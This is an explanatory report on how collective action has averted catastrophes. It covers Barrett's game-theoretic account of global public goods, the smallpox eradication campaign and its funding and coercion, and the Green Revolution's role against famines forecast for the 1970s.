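# How catastrophes have been prevented by collective action: the historical cases and what made them work

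## What counts as a prevented catastrophe, and why acting together is hard

Collective action is action by several states, firms or people towards an outcome that none of them could secure as well alone. In the second half of the twentieth century it ended smallpox and nearly eliminated the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit nuclear tests and to outlaw biological and chemical weapons. Biologists halted some of their experiments until they had safety rules, and companies and public bodies corrected how their computers handled dates in time for the year 2000. In each case people saw a large harm coming and, at least by the usual account, averted it. People who fear large harms from artificial intelligence (AI) now study these cases to see whether any of what worked applies to AI.

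In this report, a catastrophe is roughly a harm that kills as many people as a major war or famine, or that disables something whole countries depend on. Prevention is action taken beforehand that makes such a harm less likely or less severe, even if it does not eliminate the danger. A near-miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not, possibly through luck. For example, a false radar alarm that a single duty officer distrusts is a near-miss that involves no collective action. If two governments then rebuild their warning systems and install a direct line between their capitals, they are making a collective attempt at prevention.

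In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett counts an effort as a success only if it leaves the world better off after subtracting its cost. Heavy spending against a danger that was never serious would fail that test, even though no disaster followed.

### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that an action prevented a catastrophe is a claim about what would have happened without that action, which nobody can observe. The claim is even harder to judge when the catastrophe was never certain. Cutting the chance of a war from 10 per cent to 2 per cent is very valuable, but nine times in ten the war would not have happened anyway. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence on its own that the action worked. Three kinds of evidence can be stronger.

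One way to estimate what an action prevented is to model the world without it. Researchers extend the trend from before the action and calculate the damage that would have followed. In the slides *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett cites such a calculation by Velders and colleagues (2007) for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals. Those chemicals also warm the climate, and the treaty cut greenhouse gases by an estimated four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, aimed to.

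Such estimates depend on the trend they assume. Barrett's own chapter points out that many countries had strong reasons to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals) without any treaty, at least up to some level. If a projection assumes that CFC use would have kept growing, those cuts are wrongly counted as effects of the treaty. The fair baseline is what each party would have done alone, which is harder to estimate than a continued trend. Barrett comes nearer to this baseline for smallpox, where he starts from the disease control already in place in 1967 and counts only the extra cost of going on to eradication.

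Comparing places that acted with places that did not avoids some of this guesswork, provided the places were otherwise alike. They seldom are, because governments that act early tend to be richer or more exposed to the harm. Comparison is also of little use when a harm falls on everyone at once, as ozone loss does, but it can still test intermediate steps, such as whether a treaty changed what governments did. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite work by Wagner (2015) showing that early adoption of the Montreal Protocol by some countries caused others to adopt it. Estimating how much ozone would have been lost without the treaty still requires a model.

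Then there are documented chains of decisions: minutes, logs, cables and testimony that record who knew what, which options they had and why they chose as they did. For near-misses this is often all there is. A good chain can show that a particular person or rule stopped a particular sequence of events. It cannot show that nothing further along would have stopped it, and the people who testify have reputations at stake. Evidence of different kinds goes wrong in different ways, so a claim that rests on two or three of them deserves much more confidence than a claim that rests on one. (The choice of cases can mislead as well, because histories of averted disasters leave out the disasters that nobody averted.)

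### Goods that nobody can be charged for

Preventing a worldwide catastrophe is a global public good because every country benefits, whether or not it helped to pay. One country's safety from smallpox does not reduce another's, and no one can exclude a country that did not pay. Countries are therefore tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

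Within a country, the state deals with this by force. It taxes people to pay for an army and prosecutes those who evade the tax. No institution has equivalent powers over states. The United Nations cannot tax, and a government that dislikes a treaty can decline to sign it. Agreements between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worthwhile to join and stay.

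How demanding that is depends on the good. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes five types. The easiest is the single-best-effort problem, which one capable party or a small group can solve for everyone. Asteroid deflection is the usual example. In 1908 an asteroid some 60 metres across exploded over a nearly empty Siberian forest with a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015). A country that can push such an object off course protects all the others, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft shifted the orbit of a small asteroid. If the protection is worth more than its whole cost to the country that gains most, that country will probably build the system whatever the others do. If the cost is higher than that but still below the combined benefit to all, several countries have to share it, as European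 states do for the physics laboratory CERN. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, notes that even these goods tend to be undersupplied, since each capable government would rather another paid.

In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on the party that does least. Eradicating smallpox was one, because a single country where the virus still circulated could reinfect the rest. Drug resistance is similar, since careless prescribing in one country breeds resistant strains that spread to the others.

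In an aggregate-effort problem, the result depends on the sum of what all parties do. A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a climate treaty loses little if Monaco stays out but a lot if one of the largest emitters does. These problems are harder to solve because when some countries cut their pollution, their industries' costs rise, production moves to countries that have not cut, and emissions there go up.

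Barrett's remaining types, mutual restraint and coordination, concern what the parties agree to do. In mutual restraint, each party refrains from something because the others do too. In a coordination problem, each party wants to do its part provided enough others do theirs. Sweden, for example, switched to driving on the right in 1967 to match its neighbours, without needing to be threatened. The categories overlap. Giving up CFCs, for instance, was both an aggregate effort and an act of mutual restraint.

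Anomaly thinks Barrett goes too far in extending the idea to human rights and human cloning, where people disagree about what would be good. This objection mostly doesn't apply to smallpox and famine, which hardly anyone wanted, but it applies more to weapons, because the governments that built them believed the weapons would make them safer.

### Two games with ten countries

A small example shows how free riding defeats an aggregate effort. Ten countries each choose whether to pay 1 towards a common defence against some harm, and each payment gives every country a benefit of 0.3, whether or not it paid. If *z* countries pay, a payer nets 0.3*z* − 1 and a non-payer gets 0.3*z*. When all ten pay, each nets 2. If only one country doesn't pay, it gets 2.7 from the other nine payments. If nobody pays, all get 0.

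A country's own payment costs it 1 and returns 0.3, so it is better off by 0.7 if it keeps its money, whatever the other nine do. If all ten governments reason this way, each ends up with 0, though each would have gained 2 if all had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

A treaty solves only part of the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, analyses a model in which countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whatever is best for them jointly, and the outsiders choose last, each for itself. With the numbers above, four countries sign. Three contributors would net −0.1 each, so a group of three would do better to contribute nothing, whereas four contributors net 0.2 each. None of the four wants to leave, because the remaining three would then stop contributing and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.2.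 A fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 1.2 outside and would get 0.5 inside. The ten countries get a total of 8 out of a possible 20, and most of that goes to the six that contribute nothing.

In the treaty game in Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), the freedom not to sign limits cooperation, even though Barrett assumes that every signatory keeps its word. The limit therefore remains even though treaties bind the states that ratify them, a rule that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies. Barrett acknowledges that the actual record of compliance is exemplary.

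Repeating the game every year does not make the full agreement hold. Suppose all ten countries pay, and agree that any country that defects must then pay alone for one round while the others pay nothing. The nine punishers would get 0.3 each in that round, but 2 each if they waived the punishment and everyone went back to paying. They would therefore waive it, and because every government can foresee this, the threat deters nobody. With only four countries in the world, the threat is credible, because each country gets 0.3 from punishing and only 0.2 from full cooperation.

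This leads to Barrett's result that, in this model, many countries can sustain full cooperation only when cooperation adds little to what they would do separately. If the benefit of each payment falls from 0.3 to 0.11, a treaty of all ten countries holds together, because if one country left, the other nine would fall below break-even and stop paying. But the ten now gain only 0.1 each, or 1 in total, compared with a possible 20 when the benefit was 0.3.

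The harm can still be large. Barrett argues that the benefit of banning ozone-destroying chemicals was so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban at home even if no other country had one. The danger was great, but only a modest part of the solution needed cooperation. Barrett also acknowledges that the model is crude, since it assumes that countries are identical and either pay or do not.

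In a weakest-link game, each country still pays 1 or nothing, but everyone gains 3 if all ten pay and nobody gains anything otherwise. If the other nine pay, a country that pays nets 2 and a country that refuses gets 0, so paying is the best reply. No treaty has to punish a country for refusing, because it loses its own benefit along with everyone else's. But if even one other country refuses, a country that pays loses 1 for nothing, so the best reply is to refuse. Universal payment and universal refusal are therefore both stable, and the difficulty is getting from refusal to payment.

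Cooperation here requires a lot of trust. A country should pay if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that all nine others will pay. If it judges each country separately, it needs to be nearly 89 per cent sure that each will pay. With 190 countries instead of ten, it needs to be more than 99 per cent sure of each.

Not every weakest-link problem is this easy to solve. Suppose one of the ten would gain only 0.5 from success. It will refuse to contribute 1 even when all the others have, leaving each of them with −1 instead of 2. The other nine can solve this by giving it about 0.06 each to cover its shortfall of 0.5.

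The second game, in which everyone knows that it takes ten payments to avert the harm, can turn into the free-rider game if nobody knows the number. Suppose that anything from one to ten payments is equally likely to be enough. Each extra payment then raises the chance of success by a tenth, and a tenth of 3 is 0.3, the same return as in the free-rider game. The Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) summarise a 2016 paper in which Barrett made the general point that uncertainty about where the threshold for catastrophe lies turns a coordination game back into one where states are tempted to defect. Scientific knowledge can therefore change what governments have reason to do, even when the size of the harm stays the same.

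### Changing the game

Since no one can enforce agreements between states, much depends on which of these games they are playing and whether an agreement can turn one into the other, as it sometimes can. In the free-rider game, for example, each member of an agreement might withhold an advantage worth 0.1 from every outsider, without losing anything itself. If six other countries are members, a country still does better outside, with a payoff of 1.2 rather than 1.1. If eight are members, it does better by joining, with a payoff of 1.7 rather than 1.6, and the last country outside then does better by joining too. The agreement has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem with a tipping point, which is roughly what the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did.

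Barrett's slides describe the international system as "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". The second judgment seems too favorable, given how confident each country in a weakest-link game must be that all the others will act. Barrett and Dannenberg are more cautious about such agreements. They find that once outsiders can retaliate, linking a public good to trade creates at best a coordination game, in which states that act separately may settle on the bad outcome. They propose a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have joined to pass the tipping point, so that no early member has to act alone.

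Scholars disagree about how much credit such treaty design deserves. Barrett emphasises that the Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out, while the Kyoto Protocol did not. Anomaly replies that this does not explain why governments wrote the two treaties so differently. He points to costs, because CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes and fossil fuels did not. If he is right, strong penalties in a treaty are partly a sign that the problem was easy to solve.

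## Smallpox eradication, 1959 to 1980

Smallpox was a viral disease that covered people in a blistering rash. Its severe form killed a fifth or more of those who caught it and scarred or blinded many survivors. In 1967 an estimated 10 to 15 million people still caught it, and perhaps 1.5 to 2 million died. It was then endemic, or continuously circulating, in 31 countries or territories. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in October 1977. Until then, even countries without smallpox had to keep vaccinating, because eradication was a weakest-link problem, in which any country that still had the disease could reinfect the others. Smallpox remains the only human disease that people have eradicated.

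Much of the detailed evidence comes from the official history that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 1988. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who ran the campaign from Geneva, helped write it, as did Isao Arita, his deputy and successor. They had reason to think well of the campaign, but they write frankly about its bad vaccine, false reports and lack of money.

### A vote without a budget

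Member states of the WHO, the United Nations health agency, set its policy in the World Health Assembly, where each has one vote. In 1955, after two years of study, the Assembly rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it again in 1958. Compulsory vaccination had ended transmission in the Soviet Union by 1936, but travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing the virus back. Zhdanov argued that countries free of smallpox were spending large sums to protect themselves from countries that still had it. The Assembly unanimously approved a global programme in 1959.

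Delegates could vote for eradication without committing any money to it. WHO staff estimated that vaccinating everyone in the endemic areas would cost $97.7 million, but the WHO's smallpox budget for 1960 was $190,640. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history, reports that governments had given the special smallpox fund $7,880 in cash by the end of 1963. India was trying to vaccinate its whole population and was short of 50 to 100 million doses a year. Fifteen countries answered an emergency appeal by pledging a total of about 15 million doses. By February 1965 the WHO had accepted only 6.6 million of these, because the rest had failed quality tests or had not yet completed them.

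The vaccination strategy also had problems. In 1964 an expert committee noted that smallpox persisted in parts of India where the number of recorded vaccinations exceeded 80 per cent of the population, and concluded that the target should be 100 per cent. Indian assessments had already found a better explanation: many vaccinations had not worked, some people had received several, and some vaccinators had invented their figures. The new target increased the doubts of the WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, who had worked in Brazil and thought even 80 per cent impossible in the Amazon.

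American support came about partly by accident. The United States was already paying for measles vaccination in West Africa, but Henderson, then at the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), thought the countries there could not afford to continue once the aid stopped. He thought eradicating smallpox might do lasting good. The White House wanted an initiative to mark a United Nations anniversary, and in November 1965 it announced a smallpox and measles campaign that eventually covered 20 countries. But the American government did not want the WHO to have a dedicated smallpox budget, because it thought the organisation should only give technical advice.

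In 1966 Candau split his budget request into the WHO's ordinary budget and a separate $2.4 million for smallpox. Approving both would raise every member's dues by about 22 per cent, so governments that had voted for eradication now had to decide whether to pay for it. The Assembly approved both, but "by only the narrowest of margins", according to *Lessons and Benefits*, the history's chapter on what the campaign achieved. The Intensified Programme began on 1 January 1967, with the goal of ending smallpox in ten years.

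### Vaccine, needles and weekly reports

Most countries had been using liquid vaccine, which spoiled in the heat. Freeze-dried vaccine stayed potent in the tropics, but only if the laboratory had made it properly. A survey in 1967 found that much of the supply fell below international standards and that some laboratories tested a batch only by vaccinating a group of children. The WHO arranged for two reference laboratories to test the vaccine, and its consultants helped laboratories in endemic countries improve. By 1971 the endemic regions were producing about 250 million doses a year.

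The bifurcated needle, which the programme introduced in 1968, holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs. The vaccinator dips it in the vial and pricks the skin several times. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that a vial went four or five times as far with this needle as with the older scratching method. The needles cost $5 per thousand, and vaccinators could sterilise and reuse them. A villager could learn the technique in 10 to 15 minutes.

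The programme also changed how it measured success. Before 1967, officials counted vaccinations. Henderson brought in the CDC's practice of surveillance, which meant collecting case reports every week, investigating them and acting on the results. Clinics had to report even when they had seen no smallpox, so that supervisors could tell a clinic with no cases from one that had stopped reporting.

Countries reported about 50,000 smallpox cases in 1965. Early field investigations suggested that this was at most one case in 20, and later surveys of facial scars suggested about one in 100. The figure of 10 to 15 million cases a year is therefore an estimate, and it could be wrong by several million.

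When a case was reported, a team isolated the patient, usually at home, vaccinated the household and people nearby, and tried to find the source of the infection. This method, known as surveillance and containment, had precedents, notably a system used in Leicester, England. Zhdanov's 1958 report recommended that system as a way to speed up eradication, but his draft resolution left it out.

### Coverage and containment

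The case for mass vaccination rests on the reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. Most estimates for smallpox fall between about 3.5 and 6. If the number is 5 and a share *p* of the population is immune, with immune people spread evenly, each patient infects an average of 5 × (1 − *p*) others. The disease dies out when that average is below 1, which requires more than 80 per cent of people to be immune. The threshold is about 71 per cent for a reproduction number of 3.5 and about 83 per cent for 6.

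The programme's own target was also 80 per cent, but mostly by coincidence. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* reports that planners chose the figure because they thought a well-run campaign could reach it. The target was for vaccination, which does not always produce immunity. If 80 per cent of people are vaccinated and the vaccine works in 95 per cent of them, only 76 per cent are immune. Each patient then infects an average of 1.2 others, and the outbreak slowly grows.

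Smallpox could also spread within a district whose average immunity was above the threshold. In a district of ten equal-sized neighbourhoods, for example, 90 per cent of people might be immune in nine of them and 10 per cent in the tenth. Average immunity would be 82 per cent, which is above the threshold, but if people in the tenth neighbourhood mostly met each other, a patient there would infect about 4.5 of them. Real districts often had such gaps in immunity because vaccinators tended to miss the same people repeatedly, especially migrants and the very poor.

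Containment also reduces the number of people each patient infects. Suppose only 60 per cent of people are immune, so that each patient infects two others. If teams find 70 per cent of outbreaks in time and prevent 80 per cent of further infections in those outbreaks, they prevent 56 per cent of all transmission. Each patient then infects 0.88 others on average, so the disease declines even though coverage is far below the threshold.

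Containing outbreaks also took much less vaccine. Raising immunity from 60 to 80 per cent in India, which had 513 million people in 1967, would have meant successfully vaccinating another 100 million. The WHO's handbook suggested vaccinating between several hundred and several thousand people around each outbreak. The teams usually had time to respond, because 10 to 14 days passed between one generation of cases and the next. An outbreak that starts with one case and doubles each generation has produced 7 cases in total after two more generations and 31 after four, or about six to eight weeks.

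Mass vaccination was still useful, since higher immunity slowed each outbreak and gave the teams more time. In some sparsely populated parts of Africa, good vaccine ended transmission even where surveillance was poor and coverage uneven. In western and central Africa, the two methods together cleared smallpox from 17 of the 21 countries within two years. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the WHO gave early priority to Brazil and Indonesia, hoping that success there would free resources for larger and harder areas. Brazil had its last cases in 1971 and Indonesia in 1972.

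### South Asia after September 1973

By the autumn of 1973, smallpox was still endemic in only five countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan. Bangladesh had eliminated it in 1970, but refugees returning after the war of independence brought it back. In northern India it persisted despite high levels of vaccination. The population was dense, health workers often concealed cases, and people carried the virus long distances. Investigators traced the source of 6,227 Indian outbreaks in 1974 and 1975, and 18 per cent had come from another state. In Ethiopia, 2 per cent of traced outbreaks had come from another region.

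WHO and Indian staff stopped waiting for reports and went looking for cases. They borrowed health workers from other programmes, more than 120,000 of them in India, and assigned each worker one to three villages a day so that they could cover a state in seven to ten days. The workers carried a picture of a patient with smallpox and asked teachers, postmen, shopkeepers and children whether they had seen anyone who looked like that. In endemic areas they repeated the search every four to eight weeks.

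The first search found thousands of unreported cases, and supervisors said that it had reached 90 per cent of villages. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, separate teams later found that it had reached fewer than half. From then on, independent assessors checked between 5 and 20 per cent of localities after each search, and any area with coverage below 85 per cent (later 90) had to be searched again. In India, the assessors visited 3 million households after every search.

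In the autumn of 1974, when cases had become rarer, the workers began going from house to house and offering a reward for reporting a case. Assessors could then test the search by asking each household whether it knew the amount of the reward. Hospitals were a problem throughout because many put smallpox patients in wards with other patients and let visitors come and go. Programme staff came to call them "smallpox transmission hospitals".

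Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974, and Bangladesh, India and Nepal did so in 1975. Eradication staff then moved to Ethiopia, where they used helicopters and local volunteers to reach scattered settlements during a civil war. They contained the last Ethiopian outbreak in August 1976, but refugees had carried the virus into Somalia. The world's last natural case occurred there in October 1977, in an unvaccinated hospital worker.

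Governments knew that some of their neighbours had hidden cases before, so they would not give up vaccination on the WHO's word alone. Independent commissions therefore visited 63 countries, each at least two years after its last known case, to judge whether local surveillance would have found any remaining smallpox. The organisers deliberately included sceptical scientists. In May 1980, the World Health Assembly accepted that smallpox was gone.

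### An unusually easy virus, and a harder one

Smallpox had no known animal host from which it could return, and no long-term human carriers. One attack usually gave lifelong immunity, and one vaccination gave long-lasting protection. Patients passed on the virus only once they had a rash, which most villagers could recognise. *Lessons and Benefits* concludes that no other human infection has this combination of features, and that success was never certain even with them.

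Polio has been harder to eradicate because one of these conditions is missing. An international campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000. According to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the campaign has cut polio cases by 99.9 per cent and cost more than $18 billion. Yet wild poliovirus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together recorded 12 cases in 2023 and 99 in 2024. The number fell by roughly half in 2025.

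Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, and most of the others cause no noticeable symptoms. When doctors find the first paralysed child, some 200 people may already have had the virus and passed it on. A team that then vaccinates the child's neighbours is several rounds of transmission too late. Testing sewage can reveal silent infection in a district but can't identify who is infected. The polio campaign therefore depends on very high vaccination coverage everywhere, the part of the smallpox strategy that had failed in northern India. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also spread among unvaccinated people and occasionally regain the ability to paralyse.

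### Moscow, Washington and Geneva

The Soviet Union and the United States supported smallpox eradication for different reasons. The Soviet Union had left the WHO in 1949 in protest at American influence and returned in the second half of the 1950s. Proposing eradication let it display its own success against smallpox and challenge the United States, which was backing a WHO campaign against malaria. It also stood to gain from fewer imported cases. American officials at first neglected smallpox eradication because they saw it as a Soviet project. By 1965, malaria eradication was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation, and President Lyndon Johnson saw supporting smallpox eradication as an inexpensive way to show goodwill.

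The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to trust each other much to cooperate on smallpox eradication. American staff and money went mainly to western and central Africa, and Soviet vaccine went largely to Asia. Neither country gave up a weapon or an advantage, and neither would have been in danger if the other had stopped contributing. The campaign is therefore a weak precedent for arms control, where each side risks something by relying on the other.

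The two countries still needed an intermediary, and the WHO served as one. CSIS describes how Soviet leaders objected to an American director but accepted Henderson after looking into his background. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Henderson settled the matter privately with his Soviet counterparts. CSIS was looking for lessons for US-China cooperation, which may have inclined it towards the encouraging parts of the story. But the official history also treats the WHO as essential, because it could approach heads of state and run programmes where a superpower would have been unwelcome. The WHO could not compel anyone, though, and until the 1970s it could barely communicate with some governments, including those of China and South Africa.

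The published accounts probably understate the Soviet contribution. They record $25.0 million from the United States between 1967 and 1979 (CSIS says $32 million) and $8.8 million from the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, and donors usually valued vaccine well below what it cost to make. In the early 1970s, production in industrialised countries cost $30 to $40 per thousand doses. At that rate, the Soviet doses were worth $42 million to $56 million.

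### A bargain that nearly went unfunded

From 1967 to 1979, international donors and the WHO spent about $98 million on the programme, and the endemic countries spent roughly $200 million. *Lessons and Benefits* estimates that in 1967 alone smallpox cost the world more than $1,350 million, counting vaccination, treatment and the lost output of people who died.

Barrett puts the ratio of benefits to costs at more than 400 to 1, but this appears to count only the international donors' money as a cost. If the saving of $1,350 million a year lasts indefinitely and is discounted at 3 per cent a year, it is worth $45 billion. That is about 460 times the donors' $98 million, but only about 150 times the full cost of $298 million.

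The benefits are uncertain too. About $1,000 million of the annual total is lost output, which the history extrapolates from a single set of Indian estimates. But even without lost output, the savings would repay the whole programme in under nine months. The remaining costs, mostly of vaccination and quarantine in rich countries, came to about $420 million a year.

In 1968 the United States alone was spending or losing about $150 million a year to keep smallpox out. It could have paid the entire $298 million cost of eradication and recovered the money in two years. Barrett finds that the financing nearly failed, although simple theory predicts that a country in that position will pay if nobody else does. The WHO's internal records support his finding. In July 1975 the smallpox unit expected to need $1.56 million for 1976 beyond its regular budget, but it had $345,000. In February 1976, when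 Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, Henderson wrote that he could not fund the work there beyond April or May.

Free riding explains some of this, but there were more ordinary reasons too. The failure of malaria eradication had made donors distrust eradication campaigns, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, refused to join another. Health ministries voted in Geneva, but separate aid agencies controlled the money. Governments planned three to five years ahead and lost interest after about six. Sweden rescued the Asian campaign from 1974 with more than $9 million for India. Staff had to make repeated personal appeals to secure nearly every large donation.

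### Credit and coercion

Some historians now argue that national campaigns between 1958 and 1967 reduced smallpox enough to keep governments interested, and that negotiations in those years made the later programme possible. They reject the familiar account, in which little happened until Henderson and the Americans took over in 1967. Arita also treated the early period as preparation, and credited Candau with defending eradication in 1966. Henderson, however, said that the campaign struggled until the United States intervened.

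The official history itself supports much of the correction. China eliminated smallpox in about 1961, but the WHO had no confirmation until 1978. Thailand, Malaysia, Iran and several other countries also eliminated it before 1967, with little outside help. After that, the programme's international professional staff never exceeded 150, while as many as 150,000 people worked on it at times, nearly all of them employed by their own countries. National officials and WHO regional offices recruited the workers and adapted the methods. Some regional offices, however, hired poor staff or refused to release unspent money to regions that needed it.

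Smallpox would probably have kept declining without the Intensified Programme, so it would be wrong to credit the programme with saving all of the 1.5 to 2 million people who were dying each year. But the disease might not have disappeared. It returned to Peru, Botswana and Bangladesh from other countries. In India it survived more than a decade of mass vaccination, then disappeared within two years of the first national searches. Smallpox usually ended in a place soon after the campaign there intensified, and because this happened at different times in different places, it is unusually good evidence that the campaigns ended the disease.

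Some of the last work in South Asia was coercive. *Lessons and Benefits* describes villagers as usually willing, even eager, to help. But the historian Paul Greenough later collected accounts of teams in India and Bangladesh that entered homes by force between 1973 and 1975, chased people who ran away, and vaccinated them against their will. Some of these accounts were by foreign doctors who had taken part. Nobody knows how common this was, or whether eradication depended on it. It may have hindered the search for cases in places, since people who feared force had a reason to hide the sick. Some patients were already avoiding hospitals because they feared forcible isolation.

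### The stocks that remain

In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker died of smallpox after catching it in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Other laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over. The virus now officially exists only at the CDC in Atlanta and at a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying both collections in June 1999, but it postponed the date and has deferred the decision several times since.

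Those who favour destroying the virus argue that an escape or theft from one of these laboratories could undo eradication, and that the danger grows as fewer people have immunity. Opponents say researchers need the virus to test drugs and vaccines in case someone else has a secret supply. They can point to the Soviet Union, which made smallpox into a weapon while donating vaccine.

Advances in biology have weakened both arguments. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company, and the genetic sequence of smallpox is public. Destroying the two collections would still remove one possible source of an outbreak, but it could no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good. Researchers who needed the virus in an emergency could probably make it again.

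## The Green Revolution and the famines expected in the 1970s

In 1967, the agronomist William Paddock and the retired diplomat Paul Paddock predicted in their bestseller *Famine 1975!* that several poor countries would run out of food by 1975 and that American wheat could save only some of them. They proposed a form of triage in which Pakistan and Tunisia would get food, but Egypt, Haiti and India would not because the Paddocks considered them beyond saving.

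The biologist Paul Ehrlich was even more pessimistic. The Montreal Gazette's *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967) reported his view that hundreds of millions would starve between 1970 and 1985 despite any crash programmes, and that the United States should stop sending food to India. *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with Anne Ehrlich, drew on a taxi ride through crowded Delhi and called population control "the only answer". Smithsonian Magazine later pointed out that Delhi then had about 2.8 million people, compared with about 8 million in Paris, and was growing mainly because people moved there for work.

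Two failed monsoons made the forecasts credible. India's grain harvest fell from about 89 million tonnes in 1964-65 to 72 million the next year, and barely recovered the year after. India already relied on American wheat, which the United States sold on easy terms under a law called PL 480, and in 1966 it imported roughly a fifth of the American crop. President Johnson released the grain in small lots to press the Indian government to invest more in farming and adopt a vigorous family planning programme. He also resented its criticism of the Vietnam War.

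Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed large numbers of people in the 1970s, but not on the scale that Ehrlich expected. The usual explanation is the Green Revolution, the spread from the mid-1960s of high-yielding wheat, rice and later other crops, along with the fertiliser and irrigation they needed. Ehrlich cannot claim that his warning prevented the disaster, since he had said that no programme could. But the fear did have effects in India, where the Ford Foundation's representative financed large family planning programmes and experiments with new contraceptives, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*. After Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, officials sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force.

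### Shorter plants

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. Nitrogen fertiliser makes them taller and their heads heavier, until the stalks fall over in wind or rain, a problem breeders call lodging. Much of the fallen grain rots or is hard to harvest, so beyond a certain point extra fertiliser is wasted.

Breeders solved this with genes for shortness, taken from a Japanese wheat and a Taiwanese rice. The genes reduce the effect of gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems. The semi-dwarf plants have short, stiff stalks that can hold up a heavy head. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) explains that semi-dwarf plants also put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves. Grain makes up roughly 30 per cent of the above-ground dry weight of a tall tropical rice plant, and about 50 per cent of a semi-dwarf's. If a hectare grows 10 tonnes of plant,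 tall rice would yield about 3 tonnes of grain and semi-dwarf rice about 5, before counting any extra growth from fertiliser.

Many traditional varieties also flower only when the days reach a certain length, which ties them to one season and a narrow band of latitudes. Norman Borlaug, the American who led wheat breeding in Mexico, grew two generations a year at two distant sites, mainly to save time. The sites differed in altitude and day length, so the plants that did well at both were largely insensitive to day length. Their descendants could grow in India and Pakistan as well as in Mexico. In rice, the same trait and faster ripening let farmers with irrigation grow two crops a year.

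In Mexico, the programme bred for disease resistance first, and in 1948 it released a wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. Fungi and insects evolve, so resistance to them seldom lasts, and breeders have to keep replacing their varieties.

Without enough water and nitrogen fertiliser, semi-dwarf varieties might do little better than the plants they replaced. The early gains therefore went mostly to irrigated land in Asia and Latin America. IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science, notes that African farmers largely ignored the new varieties in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because some were less well adapted than the old ones.

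### Foundations, ministers and farmers

The Mexican government and the Rockefeller Foundation began the wheat programme in the 1940s. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations helped found the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. The institute's main advantage was scale: it crossed an average of more than 2,500 pairs of plants a year in its early years, while India's whole rice programme was crossing a few dozen a year around 1960, according to Gollin and colleagues. A cross from 1962 produced IR8, the first rice of the new type that farmers planted very widely. The donors wanted to relieve hunger, but the American government also feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism.

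Both programmes gave their seed to any country that asked. Farmers could save part of the harvest to sow or sell to neighbours, so the varieties spread without much help from seed companies or governments.

Governments still had to make the seed worth planting. Borlaug brought semi-dwarf wheat to India in 1963, and a team under geneticist M. S. Swaminathan tested it. In 1966, agriculture minister C. Subramaniam imported about 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed, over the objections of colleagues who thought the plan too risky or too favourable to rich farmers. The government had also set up a commission to recommend support prices and a corporation to buy grain at those prices. A farmer who borrows to buy fertiliser can be ruined if a good harvest collapses the price, and a guaranteed buyer removes much of that risk. The purchases also gave the state a reserve of grain.

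By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. By 1977-78 the area had doubled, to about two-thirds of their wheat land.

### Yields, incomes and land

Evenson and Gollin (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000*, summarised a study of 11 crops, covering more than 8,000 varieties from over 400 public breeding programmes. They found that consumers generally gained because food became cheaper. Farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than the price of their crop, so those whose land did not suit the new varieties could end up poorer. According to simulations reported in *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health*, around 11 to 13 per cent fewer calories would have been available without the new varieties. That would have been very bad for people who were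 already hungry, but the figure is an average, and we can't tell from such models how many people would have died.

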